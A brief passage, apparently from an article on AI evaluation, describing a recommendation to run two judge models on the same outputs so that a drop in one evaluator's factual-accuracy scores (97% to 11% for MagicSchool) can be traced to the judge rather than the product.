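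Google's final suggestion is to run at least two different models on the same outputs, which is most useful for detecting change. If MagicSchool had run a second model alongside its factual-accuracy evaluator, the fall from 97% to 11% would have appeared in only one model's scores, suggesting that the judge caused it rather than the product.
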